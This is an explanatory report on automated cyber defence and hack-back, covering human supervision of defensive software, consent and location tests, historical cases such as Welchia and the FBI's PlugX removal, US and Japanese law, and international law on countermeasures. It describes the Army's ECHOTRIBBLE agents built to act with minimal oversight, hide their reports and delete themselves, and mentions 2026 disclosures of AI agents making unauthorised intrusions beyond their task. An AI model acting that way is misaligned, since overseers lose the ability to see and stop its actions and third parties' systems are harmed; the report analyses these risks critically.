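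Speed will make it harder to keep that promise. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytic support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so if checking the work takes only a tenth as long as doing it by hand, a person needs more than 12 working days to check what the agent produced in two.

### Britain, South Korea and the European Union

Britain plans to have its Cyber Shield running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*, but has given less detail about how people would supervise it. FutureScot reports that the system's agents would cooperate nationally but stay under the control of the organisations they protect. This would keep decisions with people who know what each machine does. The plan also needs AI that owners can trust to make safe changes in real time, and some of the capabilities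 still need research.

South Korea has an AI law, in force since January 2026, and official guidance on AI security. Kang and colleagues, two of whom work at the country's National Security Research Institute, find that neither yet sets detailed limits for defensive software or specifies what evidence it must keep. The European Union's AI Act goes further on supervision in general. As Ghanem notes, it requires that people be able to oversee and halt high-risk AI and know about automation bias. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not govern a European version of the Army's programme.

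### Is setting limits a form of control?

When a hospital approves limits for its defence software in March and the software isolates a computer in November, it is debatable whether a person controlled that action or is only accountable for it.

In *The End of the Loop*, the American military lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop, because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, and on the loop if it includes only the car's speed. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no standard for how good the person's involvement must be and leave out the people who made decisions earlier. His own standard is "meaningful human control", which people can exercise at different stages of a system's development and use.

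Setting limits in advance also gives people more time to think. Someone who writes a limit in March can consult nurses, test the rule on old alarms and ask what happens if the detector fails, whereas in November the same person might have only 12 seconds to respond to a prompt. The captain of the Vincennes had several minutes to decide and approved his shot personally, but he was badly wrong. If control means the ability to shape what happens, a well-tested rule can give a supervisor more control than a rushed approval.

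The case against approving a type of action in advance is that nobody judges the particular case. Nobody in March knew that a surgeon would be using that computer in November, so nobody weighed the risk to her patient against the risk from an intruder. Dave Chismon of the NCSC had this kind of judgement in mind when he argued that a person has to weigh each defensive action. Yazdinejad and colleagues add that responsibility for an automatic isolation may be spread among the designers, vendor, operator and owner. The manager who signed the limits may then be blamed for an automated decision that nobody foresaw.

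Each argument is right about a different kind of system. A rule that suspends an account for an hour after 20 strange logins does what its author expects, so approving it is a form of control even if the author is asleep when it runs. But the owner of a planner that may choose any "proportionate" response can't predict what it will do, so approving it mostly determines who will be held responsible if it does harm.

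A practical test is whether the staff can write down the worst the software could do in one night within its limits, and accept it. For the hospital, that might be 20 locked accounts and five isolated computers, none of them in intensive care. If the software may disable outside servers, the hospital's staff couldn't write down the worst case, because they don't know what else is running on those servers.

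## When does a defensive response become an operation against another network?

A defensive response becomes an operation against another network when it enters or alters a computer whose owner has not agreed to it. Lawyers and governments also use other tests, based on where the software acts, how much harm it does or why somebody used it. The choice of test matters because the same response by the hospital with the stolen password could count as defence under one test and as an attack on a third party under another.

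### Seven response actions in order of reach

| Response action | What it does, and to whom | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic at the network's own edge | The sender can no longer reach the network | The defender's |
| Set up a decoy | The intruder wastes time in a fake machine while the defender watches | The defender's |
| Plant a tracking file | A stolen document reveals the address of the computer that opens it | The defender's for a simple link, but the computer owner's if the file runs code |
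| Redirect hostile traffic | Infected computers connect to the defender's server instead of the criminals' | That of the company managing the name or route, or a court's |
| Remove malware from other people's machines | Files disappear from computers that belong to the intruder's victims | Each owner's, or a court's |
| Disable a server | The operator and every customer lose service | The owner's, or that of an authority with legal power over the server |
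| Destroy data | Anyone who needs the data loses it, perhaps for good | That of the server's owner and the data's owner, or of such an authority |

Decoys are close to harmless, since nobody has a good reason to visit one. But an intruder can attack somebody else from a decoy, so careful operators restrict what decoys can send out.

A tracking file, often called a beacon, is usually a document with a hidden link to a tiny image on the defender's server. When somebody opens the document, their computer requests the image, as it would for any web page, and the defender learns the computer's internet address. The person who opened it may be the thief, a police officer or another victim. Many intruders connect through relays, so the defender learns only the relay's address. Some beacons also run a program that lists the computer's files or users. Running such a program is hard to distinguish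 from breaking in, even though the thief carried it there.

Defenders typically use a "sinkhole" to redirect infected computers. Malware often looks up its command server by name. If the company that manages that name points it at the defender's server, the infected computers connect there and the criminals lose contact with them. Nothing changes on those computers unless the defender also sends them a command, as in the Coreflood case.

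Destroying data on a server needs agreement from both the server's owner and the data's owner, because the server's owner rarely owns everything on it. Wiping the rented server could destroy another victim's only copy of some data, along with evidence the police need.

### Harm to outsiders from actions at home

The hospital can block the rented server's address without anyone's permission. But the block also cuts the hospital off from other customers at that address, and one of them might be the laboratory that sends its blood results. In August 2022, Austrian internet providers blocked 11 Cloudflare addresses to enforce a copyright order. The providers' customers lost access to thousands of unrelated websites, because many sites share one address.

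Shared blocklists multiply the effect. If 1,000 hospitals use one vendor's list of hostile addresses and the laboratory ends up on it, the laboratory loses 1,000 customers at once, although each hospital has changed only its own firewall.

Rerouting can do more damage. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and routers follow the most specific announcement. On 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to 256 of YouTube's addresses and discarding the traffic. The announcement leaked to its provider in Hong Kong, which passed it on. YouTube was announcing a larger block of 1,024 addresses, so routers elsewhere chose Pakistan Telecom's more specific route, and much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours. Pakistan Telecom was censoring a website, but defensive software that reroutes an attack could make the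 same mistake.

Even a defensive action approved by a court can accidentally harm third parties. In June 2014, after hearing only Microsoft's side, a federal judge in Nevada let Microsoft take over web domains belonging to another company, No-IP. Microsoft planned to filter out the addresses that criminals were using to control malware and let all other traffic through, but its servers couldn't handle the load. By No-IP's account, millions of innocent users lost their connections.

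### Location, effect, consent and purpose

The distinction between passive and active defence rests on whether a response acts inside or outside the defender's network. This is the easiest limit for software to follow, because an administrator can deny it access to anything outside. But the distinction fits modern networks imperfectly. A hospital may keep its records on a cloud company's machines, and nurses may read them on laptops at home. Sinkholes are also hard to classify, because infected computers connect to a server that the defender controls. A better test is where the change happens. A command that deletes a file on a stranger's computer acts outside the network even if that computer connected first.

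Harm is a good reason to forbid an action, but a poor test of whether the action is an operation against somebody else. If only harmful actions counted, the hospital could secretly copy a log from the rented server without this being an operation, because nothing would stop working, even though the hospital would be reading a stranger's files. Blocking the laboratory's address might count as an operation against the laboratory, even though the hospital had only stopped responding to it.

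Consent handles both cases better, and it doesn't have to be slow. A nurse can sign a policy that lets the hospital delete malware from her laptop, and the hospital's software can then delete it in seconds. The hospital can also arrange in advance for a hosting company to act on its reports. Consent is harder to get when the owner is unknown or there are thousands of owners, and a court may then have to decide for them. The hosting company can agree to switch off its own machine, but its contracts limit what it may do to the customers who rent space there. If a government agency acts across a border, the other country's sovereignty matters as well as the owner's wishes.

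*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt, 2020) classifies a state's cyber operation as defensive if it responds directly to another state's hostile operation that is under way or about to start, for example by disabling the computers carrying it out. Schmitt considers a response that hits different computers a borderline case, but counts it as offensive even though the motive was defensive. This test is narrower than one based on purpose alone, which would excuse too much because nearly everyone who hacks back means to protect something.

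The same test can be applied to the hospital, although a private hospital is not a state. Suppose the intruder sends commands from one rented server and keeps unrelated stolen files on a second. Disabling the command server would be defensive, but disabling the second server would be offensive, even if losing it hurt the intruder more. If the intruder has moved on by the time the hospital strikes, the command server is no longer part of an attack. Responding quickly reduces this risk but leaves less time to find out who owns the server. It may belong to another victim, so even a response that Schmitt would call defensive can hurt someone innocent.

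The table applies the four lines to five things the hospital might do. "Yes" means the action counts as an operation against another network, and the last column uses Schmitt's test.

| Action | Location | Effect | Consent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the server's address | No | Yes, if it cuts off the laboratory | No | No |
| Delete malware from a nurse's laptop at home, under a signed policy | Yes | No | No | No |
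| Copy a log from the server in secret | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Disable the command server | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disable the second server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Consent gives the most sensible answer in every row, but a rule based on location is easier to build into software. The hospital can combine the two by listing the outside machines whose owners have consented and treating them as part of its own network.

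The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a temporary law that Congress has had to extend, took a similar approach. It authorised companies to use "defensive measures" on their own systems and, with written consent, on other people's. It excluded any measure that gave unauthorised access to a third party's system or substantially harmed that system.

### Welchia, 2003

Welchia was a worm that repaired the computers it broke into. In August 2003 another worm, Blaster, was spreading through a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft already had a patch. Welchia appeared on 18 August, a week after Blaster, and used the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It then searched for more computers to infect. Its unknown author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

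Welchia sent test messages to huge numbers of addresses to find those computers, and the traffic overloaded whole networks. Air Canada had trouble checking in passengers. In September the worm knocked out the State Department's system for checking the names of visa applicants for about nine hours.

Everything after the release was automatic. One person, or a small group, had chosen the flaw, the repair and the end date, and no owner or judge had agreed to any of these choices. Even a correct repair can do harm if the computer restarts while somebody is relying on it, and only the owner is likely to know when a restart is safe.

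### MonsterMind, 2014

Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a programme called MonsterMind in an interview with the journalist James Bamford, which *Wired* published in August 2014. He said it would scan traffic entering the United States for patterns that marked the start of an attack and block the attack automatically. He said it could also counterattack the apparent source with no human involved.

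Snowden's main objection was that attackers can disguise where they are. An attack from China might seem to come from Russia, and the software might then hit a Russian hospital. He also pointed out that the NSA would have to analyse virtually all traffic coming in from abroad to make the system work.

The NSA did not comment, and no public evidence shows that it ever ran MonsterMind in this form. The story is therefore evidence only that a well-placed insider believed the agency was working on automatic retaliation. In his account, people would have written the rules, but nobody, including a judge, would have decided on any particular strike. Blocking and striking back should be judged separately, because blocking could cut off innocent senders, whereas striking back could damage a machine whose owner had done nothing.

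### The FBI's removals of malware

The FBI has deleted malware from private computers with a judge's approval but without asking the owners first. In early 2021 hackers broke into many organisations' Microsoft Exchange email servers and installed "web shells", small programs that let them return later. Microsoft released patches on 2 March, but these did not remove web shells already installed. On 9 April a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to delete web shells from the servers, and the Justice Department announced the operation four days later.

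The FBI connected to each web shell, copied it as evidence and commanded the server to delete it. This removed one early group's remaining web shells from hundreds of computers in the United States. Agents did not install the patch or look for other malware, so an intruder could still have got back in. The FBI tried to notify the owners afterwards.

A computer executed each deletion, but people had identified the web shells and written the command, and a judge had approved the search. The warrant came more than five weeks after the patches. Waiting was risky because other criminals could have used the web shells during that time. But the web shells were still there when the warrant came, so the FBI could do some good without acting in seconds.

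The removal announced on 14 January 2025 was larger and more automatic. It targeted PlugX, malware that the Justice Department says a group called Mustang Panda used on behalf of the Chinese government. One version spread through USB sticks and kept contacting a server its operators had abandoned. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia bought the server's address for $7, and infected computers began to connect to it.

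PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia could have sent it to every infected computer that contacted it, but instead offered to help national authorities decide what to do in their own countries. French police used the command in 2024 with Sekoia's help. The FBI tested the command to confirm that it would not disrupt the computers' normal functions or collect their contents. In August 2024 the Justice Department obtained the first of nine warrants from a court in Pennsylvania. By the time the last expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States. The FBI then notified owners through their internet providers. The command could not remove PlugX from USB sticks, so some computers may have been reinfected.

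The warrants set limits on the malware, the country, the command and the dates, and software acted within them without the judge considering each of the 4,258 computers. A hospital can approve a type of action in advance in a similar way, but here the judge was independent of the people who wanted to act, and the FBI had months to test one command whose effects it could predict. Welchia's author also meant to remove malware, but had no such check and built in a search for new victims that did much of the damage.

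### American law and the hack-back bills

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American computer-crime law, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation to get information, or to damage one. It contains no exception for self-defence, so copying the log from the rented server could be a crime. The act exempts lawfully authorised investigations by law enforcement, but a hospital can't authorise its own. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may sue.

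Representative Tom Graves tried to change this with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which he introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. The bill would have protected victims from prosecution, though not from lawsuits, if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt a continuing attack or monitor the attacker's behaviour. They would have had to notify the FBI first. They could have destroyed their own stolen data but not anybody else's. The bill separately exempted beacons that did not destroy data, impair the computer or create a back door. Congress never voted on it.

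In 2021 Senators Steve Daines and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed only a study of the question, but that proposal did not become law either. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the president license private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals, as governments once licensed privateers to attack enemy ships. In July 2026 Waterman (2026) reported in *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* that a Senate committee had since approved a pilot for private-sector hacking. Committee approval does not change the law, and any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

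### The 2026 strategy and the August memorandum

The White House has moved faster than Congress, releasing President Trump's cyber strategy on 6 March 2026. The strategy pledged to use agentic AI for "network defense and disruption". In a passage that Cyber Daily reproduces, it also promises AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive" intruders. A defender can do all three on its own network, for example with decoys. Disruption usually happens on somebody else's network, yet the strategy covers defence and disruption in a single pledge. In *When AI runs the operations*, Kraprayoon and Ee read the strategy as a shift from using AI as a security tool to using agents for both defence and offensive disruption.

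A pledge does not give an agent legal permission to act. In *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that the strategy has only four pages of substance and does not address the gap between what agents can do and the operations it describes. That gap has probably narrowed since March, but better agents would not determine whose networks they may enter.

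The strategy also promised incentives for private companies to disrupt adversaries' networks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) listed questions that had stalled the hack-back debate for years, including how the government would vet companies, who would approve targets and who would be liable for mistakes.

A presidential memorandum of 12 August answered some of them. It set up a programme under which vetted companies can act against foreign criminal groups on behalf of the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Cooley explains that the memorandum covers two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a network to gather information. In an effects operation, it disrupts or destroys systems or data. Entering a network is therefore enough to count as an operation, even if it causes no harm.

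Officials must approve each operation. A company that strays outside the approved scope, for instance by hitting an American's computer by mistake, must stop at once, limit the damage and report it. It must also put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) notes that news coverage soon called the participants "cyber privateers". The label is a little misleading, because privateers generally picked their own targets at sea and lived off what they captured.

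Liability remains unsettled. Cooley considers it unclear whether the exemption for law enforcement would protect a company acting for the government, and an American contract gives no immunity from another country's hacking laws. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* found that the memorandum lacked details that would determine whether the programme succeeds. The memorandum gave officials until 11 October to set the operating procedures and minimum standards for companies.

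None of this lets the hospital's software disable the rented server on its own. The programme is for approved companies, and people must approve each operation individually, even if software carries out the steps.

### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan has given the state the power to act outside the defended network. In May 2025 its parliament passed legislation that lets specially designated police officers enter and neutralise servers used in serious cyberattacks, including servers abroad. The Self-Defense Forces can help against particularly sophisticated attacks if the prime minister orders it. The government can also analyse technical data, such as internet addresses, from communications that cross Japan's borders, but not the content of messages. The legislation takes effect in stages, with full operation planned for 2027.

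An independent committee must normally approve a neutralisation beforehand. If there is no time, officials may act first and notify the committee afterwards. Officials must also consult the foreign minister if the server is abroad.

The urgent procedure waives the committee's prior approval when an outward response cannot wait, but an officer still has to decide. It gives a Japanese hospital no power to attack a server itself, and the hospital would have to persuade the authorities that its case was serious enough. This is slower than automated hack-back, but it leaves the decision with officials who answer for the consequences abroad.

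### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army's plans for a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE suggest that there may be little difference between a defensive agent and an offensive one. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents that Army Cyber Command circulated to possible contractors. They describe agents that would move through networks by themselves, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". A company could use almost the same words to sell software that hunts for intruders on a hospital's network. However, a question-and-answer document states that the programme is mainly for offensive missions.

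In *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, Stanciuc (2026) describes public slides from a June event that include a worked example. In the example, the software starts from one laptop, searches the local network and builds a separate version of itself for each type of device there, such as an iPad or a Windows computer. According to the organisers' website, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems with no outside connection. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

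Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarises further details from Biddle's report. The Army could give the agents preset triggers for what to attack and where. The agents would send back as little as possible, hide the messages they did send, and delete themselves when they finished.

Much of this would suit a defensive agent too, because it also has to recognise unfamiliar devices, follow an intruder from one to the next and remove what it finds, perhaps without a connection to its operators. The NATO group's proposed agent for tanks and drones needed some of the same abilities. The clearest difference is secrecy. A defensive agent may hide from an intruder, but it has no reason to hide from the network's owner, and it should leave a full record of what it did, as Project Griffin, the Army's defensive pilot, requires.

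Defensive software can easily turn to attack, because an agent that can delete malware can usually delete other files. What it does depends on its target list and its access. If someone adds an outside address to its list of threats and nothing else blocks the connection, the agent may attack the system at that address using the capabilities it already has. The network's own access controls, and not just the agent's instructions, should therefore stop it from acting outside the network.

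ECHOTRIBBLE is at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 proposals, five presented in October, and the Army and its partner, a non-profit innovation centre, chose one company on 8 October but did not name it. The slides gave a date of about 23 November for a prototype, roughly six months after work began. But the company had no contract yet when Stanciuc reported the choice, so if the work takes six months, the prototype is unlikely before April 2027. Pearl (2026), in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, also found no clear sign that the Army had a working tool.

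In August Lieutenant General Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said that people were still responsible for all risk and that the command had not let any agents take risks on their own, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. He was describing agents on the Pentagon's own network. An agent working with minimal oversight on an enemy's disconnected system could hardly meet the same standard, because nobody could reach it to answer a question.

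### The case for acting outward

Blocking protects one network at a time. Suppose a server is attacking 200 hospitals and 5% of them fail to block it. The intruder gets into ten hospitals, and disabling the server early enough would have protected those ten. If the intruder needs a day to set up a replacement, they also lose a day of attacking everyone else. Disabling an attacker's equipment is most useful when it is hard to replace and defenders can strike all of it at once, and much less useful against a rented server that is easily replaced.

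Americans reported more than $20.8 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to a White House figure repeated in HSToday's *President Trump Expands Federal Cyber Efforts Against Transnational Criminal Networks*. Losses this large make governments impatient. Many of the criminals live in countries that will not arrest them, so disrupting their computers may be the only way to stop them. Cooley points out that private companies own most of the world's online infrastructure, which gives them information and skills that governments lack.

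Attackers' use of AI strengthens this case. Kraprayoon and Ee describe a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and automated 80% to 90% of the work. If such agents can attack hundreds of organisations at once, some of those organisations will not defend themselves in time. But this is a stronger reason to cut off the agents' accounts and servers with the providers' help than to hack the machines they pass through. A provider can close an account quickly, without breaking into anything, and can check who else would lose service.

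The PlugX removal is probably the best evidence for acting on computers outside the defender's own network. Thousands of owners did not know their computers were infected, the FBI could test the remedy, and nobody needed the file that was deleted. The case for disabling a server in use is much weaker, because its legitimate customers would immediately lose service.

### The objections

Hitting the wrong target is the most serious danger. In Biddle's report, Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, raised the possibility that an adversary could be controlling an attack from inside an American water utility, and that an agent might take the utility down on the way to its target. Small organisations with no security staff would be especially exposed. Schmitt's test covers only part of this problem, because the utility's computers would be carrying out the attack, so disabling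 them could count as defensive even if people lost their water supply.

Agents may also misunderstand what their operators want. William Marcellino of RAND, a research organisation, told Biddle that current public AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier see when an action is a bad idea. He may underrate the newest models, but the unauthorised intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that a technically skilled agent can still go beyond its task.

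Ferren warns that companies that help attack foreign governments' networks also risk retaliation and legal trouble abroad. The August programme reduces these risks by aiming at criminals, but a government may protect a criminal group or share servers with it. A company might also learn only afterwards whose machine it had hit. The $1 million it stands to forfeit could be far less than a water utility or hospital would lose if hit, and punishing the company would not necessarily compensate the victim.

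Operations against other networks are also harder to stop than blocks on the defender's own network. The hospital can delete a bad firewall rule in seconds, but it may be unable to stop a program running on somebody else's server. The August memorandum requires companies to halt an operation as soon as it goes astray. That would be very difficult with an agent that copies itself and reports back as little as possible, because its operators might not know that it had gone astray or how many copies they had to stop.

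## Can an automated countermeasure be lawful?

An automated countermeasure can be lawful in principle, but a state that launches one within seconds will rarely have had time to meet the legal conditions. In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state uses to press the state responsible for a wrongful act to stop it. Disabling a server abroad may break several rules, but blocking traffic at a hospital's own firewall breaks none and is therefore not a countermeasure.

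International law mostly binds states. A state breaches it when an act attributable to that state violates a duty it owes to another. If a private hospital hacks back into a foreign server on its own initiative, it may commit a crime in the country where the server is located, but its own state has not usually broken international law. However, a state is responsible for groups that act on its instructions, so if a company hacking criminals under the American programme of August 2026 hits the wrong server, the United States may be responsible.

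### What an outward action may breach

Sovereignty is the rule a hack-back is most likely to violate. It gives each state authority over the computers on its territory, whoever owns them. Schmitt describes two kinds of violation, the first of which is causing a serious enough effect on another state's territory. Physical damage clearly qualifies, and so does a permanent loss of function under the prevailing view. Damage that forces the owner to replace parts also counts, as in the 2012 attack on 35,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. States disagree about whether less serious effects violate sovereignty. France regards any cyberattack by a state on French systems as a breach, and in 2024 the African Union took a similarly strict view of unauthorised access.

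In the second kind of sovereignty violation, a state interferes with or takes over something only a government may do, such as running elections or enforcing the law. This requires no damage. If police software enters a server in another country to collect evidence without that country's consent, it violates sovereignty even if it changes nothing. An intelligence agency that copied the same data would probably not violate it, because most lawyers consider espionage lawful in itself.

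Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that current international law did not specifically ban violating territorial sovereignty there, beyond the ban on intervention. Britain has repeated this view since. Schmitt found in 2020 that no other state had publicly adopted it, though the Pentagon's top lawyer had shown some sympathy for it. If Britain is right, a state could often disable a foreign server briefly without having to justify it. But a British agency that did this in France would be relying on a view of the law that France rejects.

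The ban on intervention is narrower. A state breaches it by coercing another state on matters which that state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections or foreign policy. Coercion means taking away the choice, and in Schmitt's view it has to be deliberate. He gives the example of a state that secretly uses ransomware against another country's only international port, which is intervention if the aim is to force the country to ship goods through the attacker's ports, but not if the attacker just wants the ransom. A hack-back will seldom count as intervention, because international law does not leave states free to decide whether to attack other countries' computers.

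The UN Charter also bans the use of force. Many states judge whether a cyber operation counts as force by its scale and effects (Haataja, 2024, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*). An operation that injures people or destroys equipment, as a bomb would, is likely to count, while taking a website offline for an hour is unlikely to.

### Who answers for the software

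A state is still responsible when its software chooses the target. Schmitt points out that autonomous systems are not independent actors in law, since people program them and decide to use them. If a military unit switches on such a tool, the tool's acts are the state's acts, even if nobody in the unit could have foreseen them. Haataja similarly describes autonomy as a form of control that people exercise in advance.

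It is much harder to attribute the incoming attack to another state. Software can often trace an attack to an address or a machine, but that alone does not make a state legally responsible. The state must, for example, have carried out the attack through one of its own agencies, instructed or controlled the group that did, or later adopted the act as its own. The proof may be an intercepted phone call or a payment, which would not appear in the defended network's data. An agent that has learned from past cases may also attribute attacks to familiar suspects too readily. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, gives the example of software that focuses on Iran and overlooks other attackers.

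International law sets no clear standard of proof. Britain, France and the United States say they need not publish their evidence, while the Netherlands considers the burden of proof heavy when a state claims self-defence. The lack of a clear standard gives governments some freedom, but it means nobody can tell a programmer what level of confidence would be enough.

### Countermeasures

A state may take countermeasures only against another state that has already wronged it. The purpose must be to make that state stop or repair the harm, not to punish it. The measures must be temporary, as reversible as possible and proportionate to the injury, and most lawyers think they must not involve force. They may target computers other than those behind the attack. Schmitt classes disabling a different server as an offensive operation, but it could still be a lawful countermeasure if it pressured the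 responsible state to stop.

The rules on notice are the hardest to follow at machine speed. They come from articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. Before acting, the injured state must call on the responsible state to stop. It must also announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, but it may skip the announcement and the offer if it urgently needs to protect its rights.

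Stroppa argues in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* that the exception for urgent countermeasures does not waive the initial call to stop. On that reading, software could not answer an attack immediately, even in an emergency. Schmitt is more permissive and would allow a countermeasure without notice if the state can make a convincing case that it had no alternative. He notes that France, the Netherlands and the United States reject a duty to give notice when it would make the countermeasure less likely to work, and that Britain rejects it when notice would reveal a secret capability.

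Stroppa's view has more support in the Commission's text, and Schmitt's in what states say. Software could in theory email a demand to a foreign ministry and strike a second later, but that would defeat the purpose of the demand because nobody would have time to comply.

Software can perform some of the checks that a lawful countermeasure requires. It can confirm that a server is still sending commands, and it can end a countermeasure after an hour and restore the original settings. Officials can decide beforehand which systems the software must never touch and limit it to reversible methods. But a person has to judge at the time whether the intrusion breaks international law, which state is responsible and whether that state has stopped.

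Proportionality can be settled partly in advance, because a countermeasure need not exactly match the wrong it answers. Margulies relies on a 1978 dispute about air travel. France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its route from San Francisco to Paris. The United States responded by threatening to block all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The arbitrators did not find this clearly disproportionate, although France had objected only to the change of plane. They said proportionality could at best be judged approximately.

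Margulies concludes that an injured state should get a "margin of appreciation", meaning some freedom to do slightly more harm than it suffered. Without it, a careful state would always do less than the law allowed, and the state that struck first would keep an advantage. The phrase comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which uses it when deferring to governments on how they apply rights at home. The idea fits less well here, because one state benefits from the leeway while another bears the extra harm.

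Even this leeway has limits. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had gone too far by diverting the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, because this deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. Margulies thinks the lasting damage mattered too. By the same reasoning, flooding a server with traffic is usually easier to justify than wiping it, since service returns when the flood stops. But if the flood closes a stock exchange for several days, investors may suffer irreversible losses.

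### Necessity

A state can plead necessity if breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It doesn't need to know who is behind the attack, or show that anyone has broken the law. It may infringe the rights of an innocent state, as long as it does not seriously impair that state's essential interests. The plea seems well suited to defence software that can identify little more than the internet address an attack came from.

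The requirement that a hack-back be "the only way" rules it out whenever a lawful alternative would work, even one that is more expensive or less convenient. The state must also not have contributed substantially to its own predicament. Schmitt stresses that the threatened interest must be essential, and that an attack on important infrastructure does not necessarily threaten such an interest. For example, an intruder who defaces a power company's website does not endanger the electricity supply.

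France regards a plea of necessity as a political decision that a government must take case by case. Stroppa found that only a few states had discussed necessity in their published positions on cyber law. One of them was Japan, which is now preparing to let police neutralise servers abroad.

Officials can list essential interests in advance, such as keeping intensive care running, and test which attacks their own defences can stop. Software can report that those defences are failing. The hardest judgement is how disabling a server would affect its other users. If one of them is an ambulance service, disabling the server could endanger an essential interest of another country.

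### Self-defence

Self-defence can justify force, so it has the highest threshold. The state must face an "armed attack", which most states consider more serious than an ordinary use of force, though the United States treats the two as equivalent. A cyber operation that kills people or causes major physical damage would qualify, but stealing data would not. States disagree about an operation that cripples an economy without causing physical damage.

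According to Stroppa, writing in 2023 or later, no state or international organisation had publicly classed a cyber operation as an armed attack. None had given even Stuxnet that label, although the malicious program damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant.

Force must also be necessary, meaning that peaceful means would fail, and proportionate, meaning that it is no more than is needed to end the attack. It must come during the attack or soon after. Some states accept force just before an attack if waiting would lose the last chance to defend. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force against an independent group in a country that did not help the group. Many would allow this only if that country is unwilling or unable to stop the group.

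Software can measure how many systems have failed, but it may not detect the effects outside the network. For example, it might detect that a controller in a power station has stopped, but not whether anyone has died. Governments also consider politics and the risk of war before they call something an armed attack, and Haataja thinks such considerations will inevitably influence the decision.

Margulies argues that a state can do much of the assessment before an attack. If one country launches an all-out cyberattack on another's electricity grid, and the victim already knows from testing that its firewalls and milder responses would fail, he would let the victim's software respond at once. He would also let the victim add up a series of small, related attacks when deciding how much force to use, but not destroy the attacker's whole grid in response to damage to machinery at one defence plant.

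This is the strongest legal argument for using force at machine speed. The law requires a judgement about necessity, but does not obviously require people to make it after the attack has begun. However, the argument holds only if the real attack resembles the one in the test, an assumption that failed for Patriot in 2003.

### Retorsion

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, so it requires no attribution, proof of a wrongful act or test of proportionality. Governments often respond to hostile cyber operations this way, by expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions, for example. Albania broke off relations with Iran in 2022 after an attack on Albanian government systems. Software can't decide to take such steps, but it can refuse traffic from another country, slow an intruder down or observe one in a decoy system.

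Stroppa finds that retorsion is the only one of the four options that states might cautiously leave to software. Officials can approve the list of permitted acts beforehand, and the software only has to stay within it. The main danger is that a supposedly lawful act turns out to be unlawful, for example if software enters a foreign network to gather information and accidentally damages that network.

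One of her examples may have this problem. She suggests that software could gain access to the attacker's network without using that access, and leave the state to decide what to do next. On the French view of sovereignty, breaking in might already be a breach, and therefore not retorsion. If states rule out that measure, most of the remaining ones take place inside the defended network.

### The hospital and the rented server

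Now suppose a government agency runs the software that protects the hospital whose password was stolen, so the software's acts are attributable to a state. The table shows whether each option could justify disabling the intruder's rented server abroad.

| | Criminals are responsible | A third country's spies are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | No, unless the server's country broke a duty to stop them | Against the spies' country only, which leaves the breach against the server's country |
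| Necessity | Only if patients are in grave and imminent danger and nothing else would work | Same |
| Self-defence | No, because a stolen password is not an armed attack | Same |
| Retorsion | No, if disabling the server breaks a rule | Same |

The spies' use of a server in another country is a serious obstacle. A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state that did wrong. The country that hosts the server has usually done nothing wrong, so it keeps its rights even if the agency has identified the spies correctly.

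Necessity could excuse a breach against that country, but the agency would struggle to show that it had no other way to protect the patients. The hospital can block the server or disconnect from the internet. If ransomware is already running on the hospital's computers, disabling the server may not stop it. The agency would have a better case if a flood of traffic cut the hospital off from something its patients need, because disconnecting would have the same effect. Even then, the hospital's internet provider can often filter the flood.

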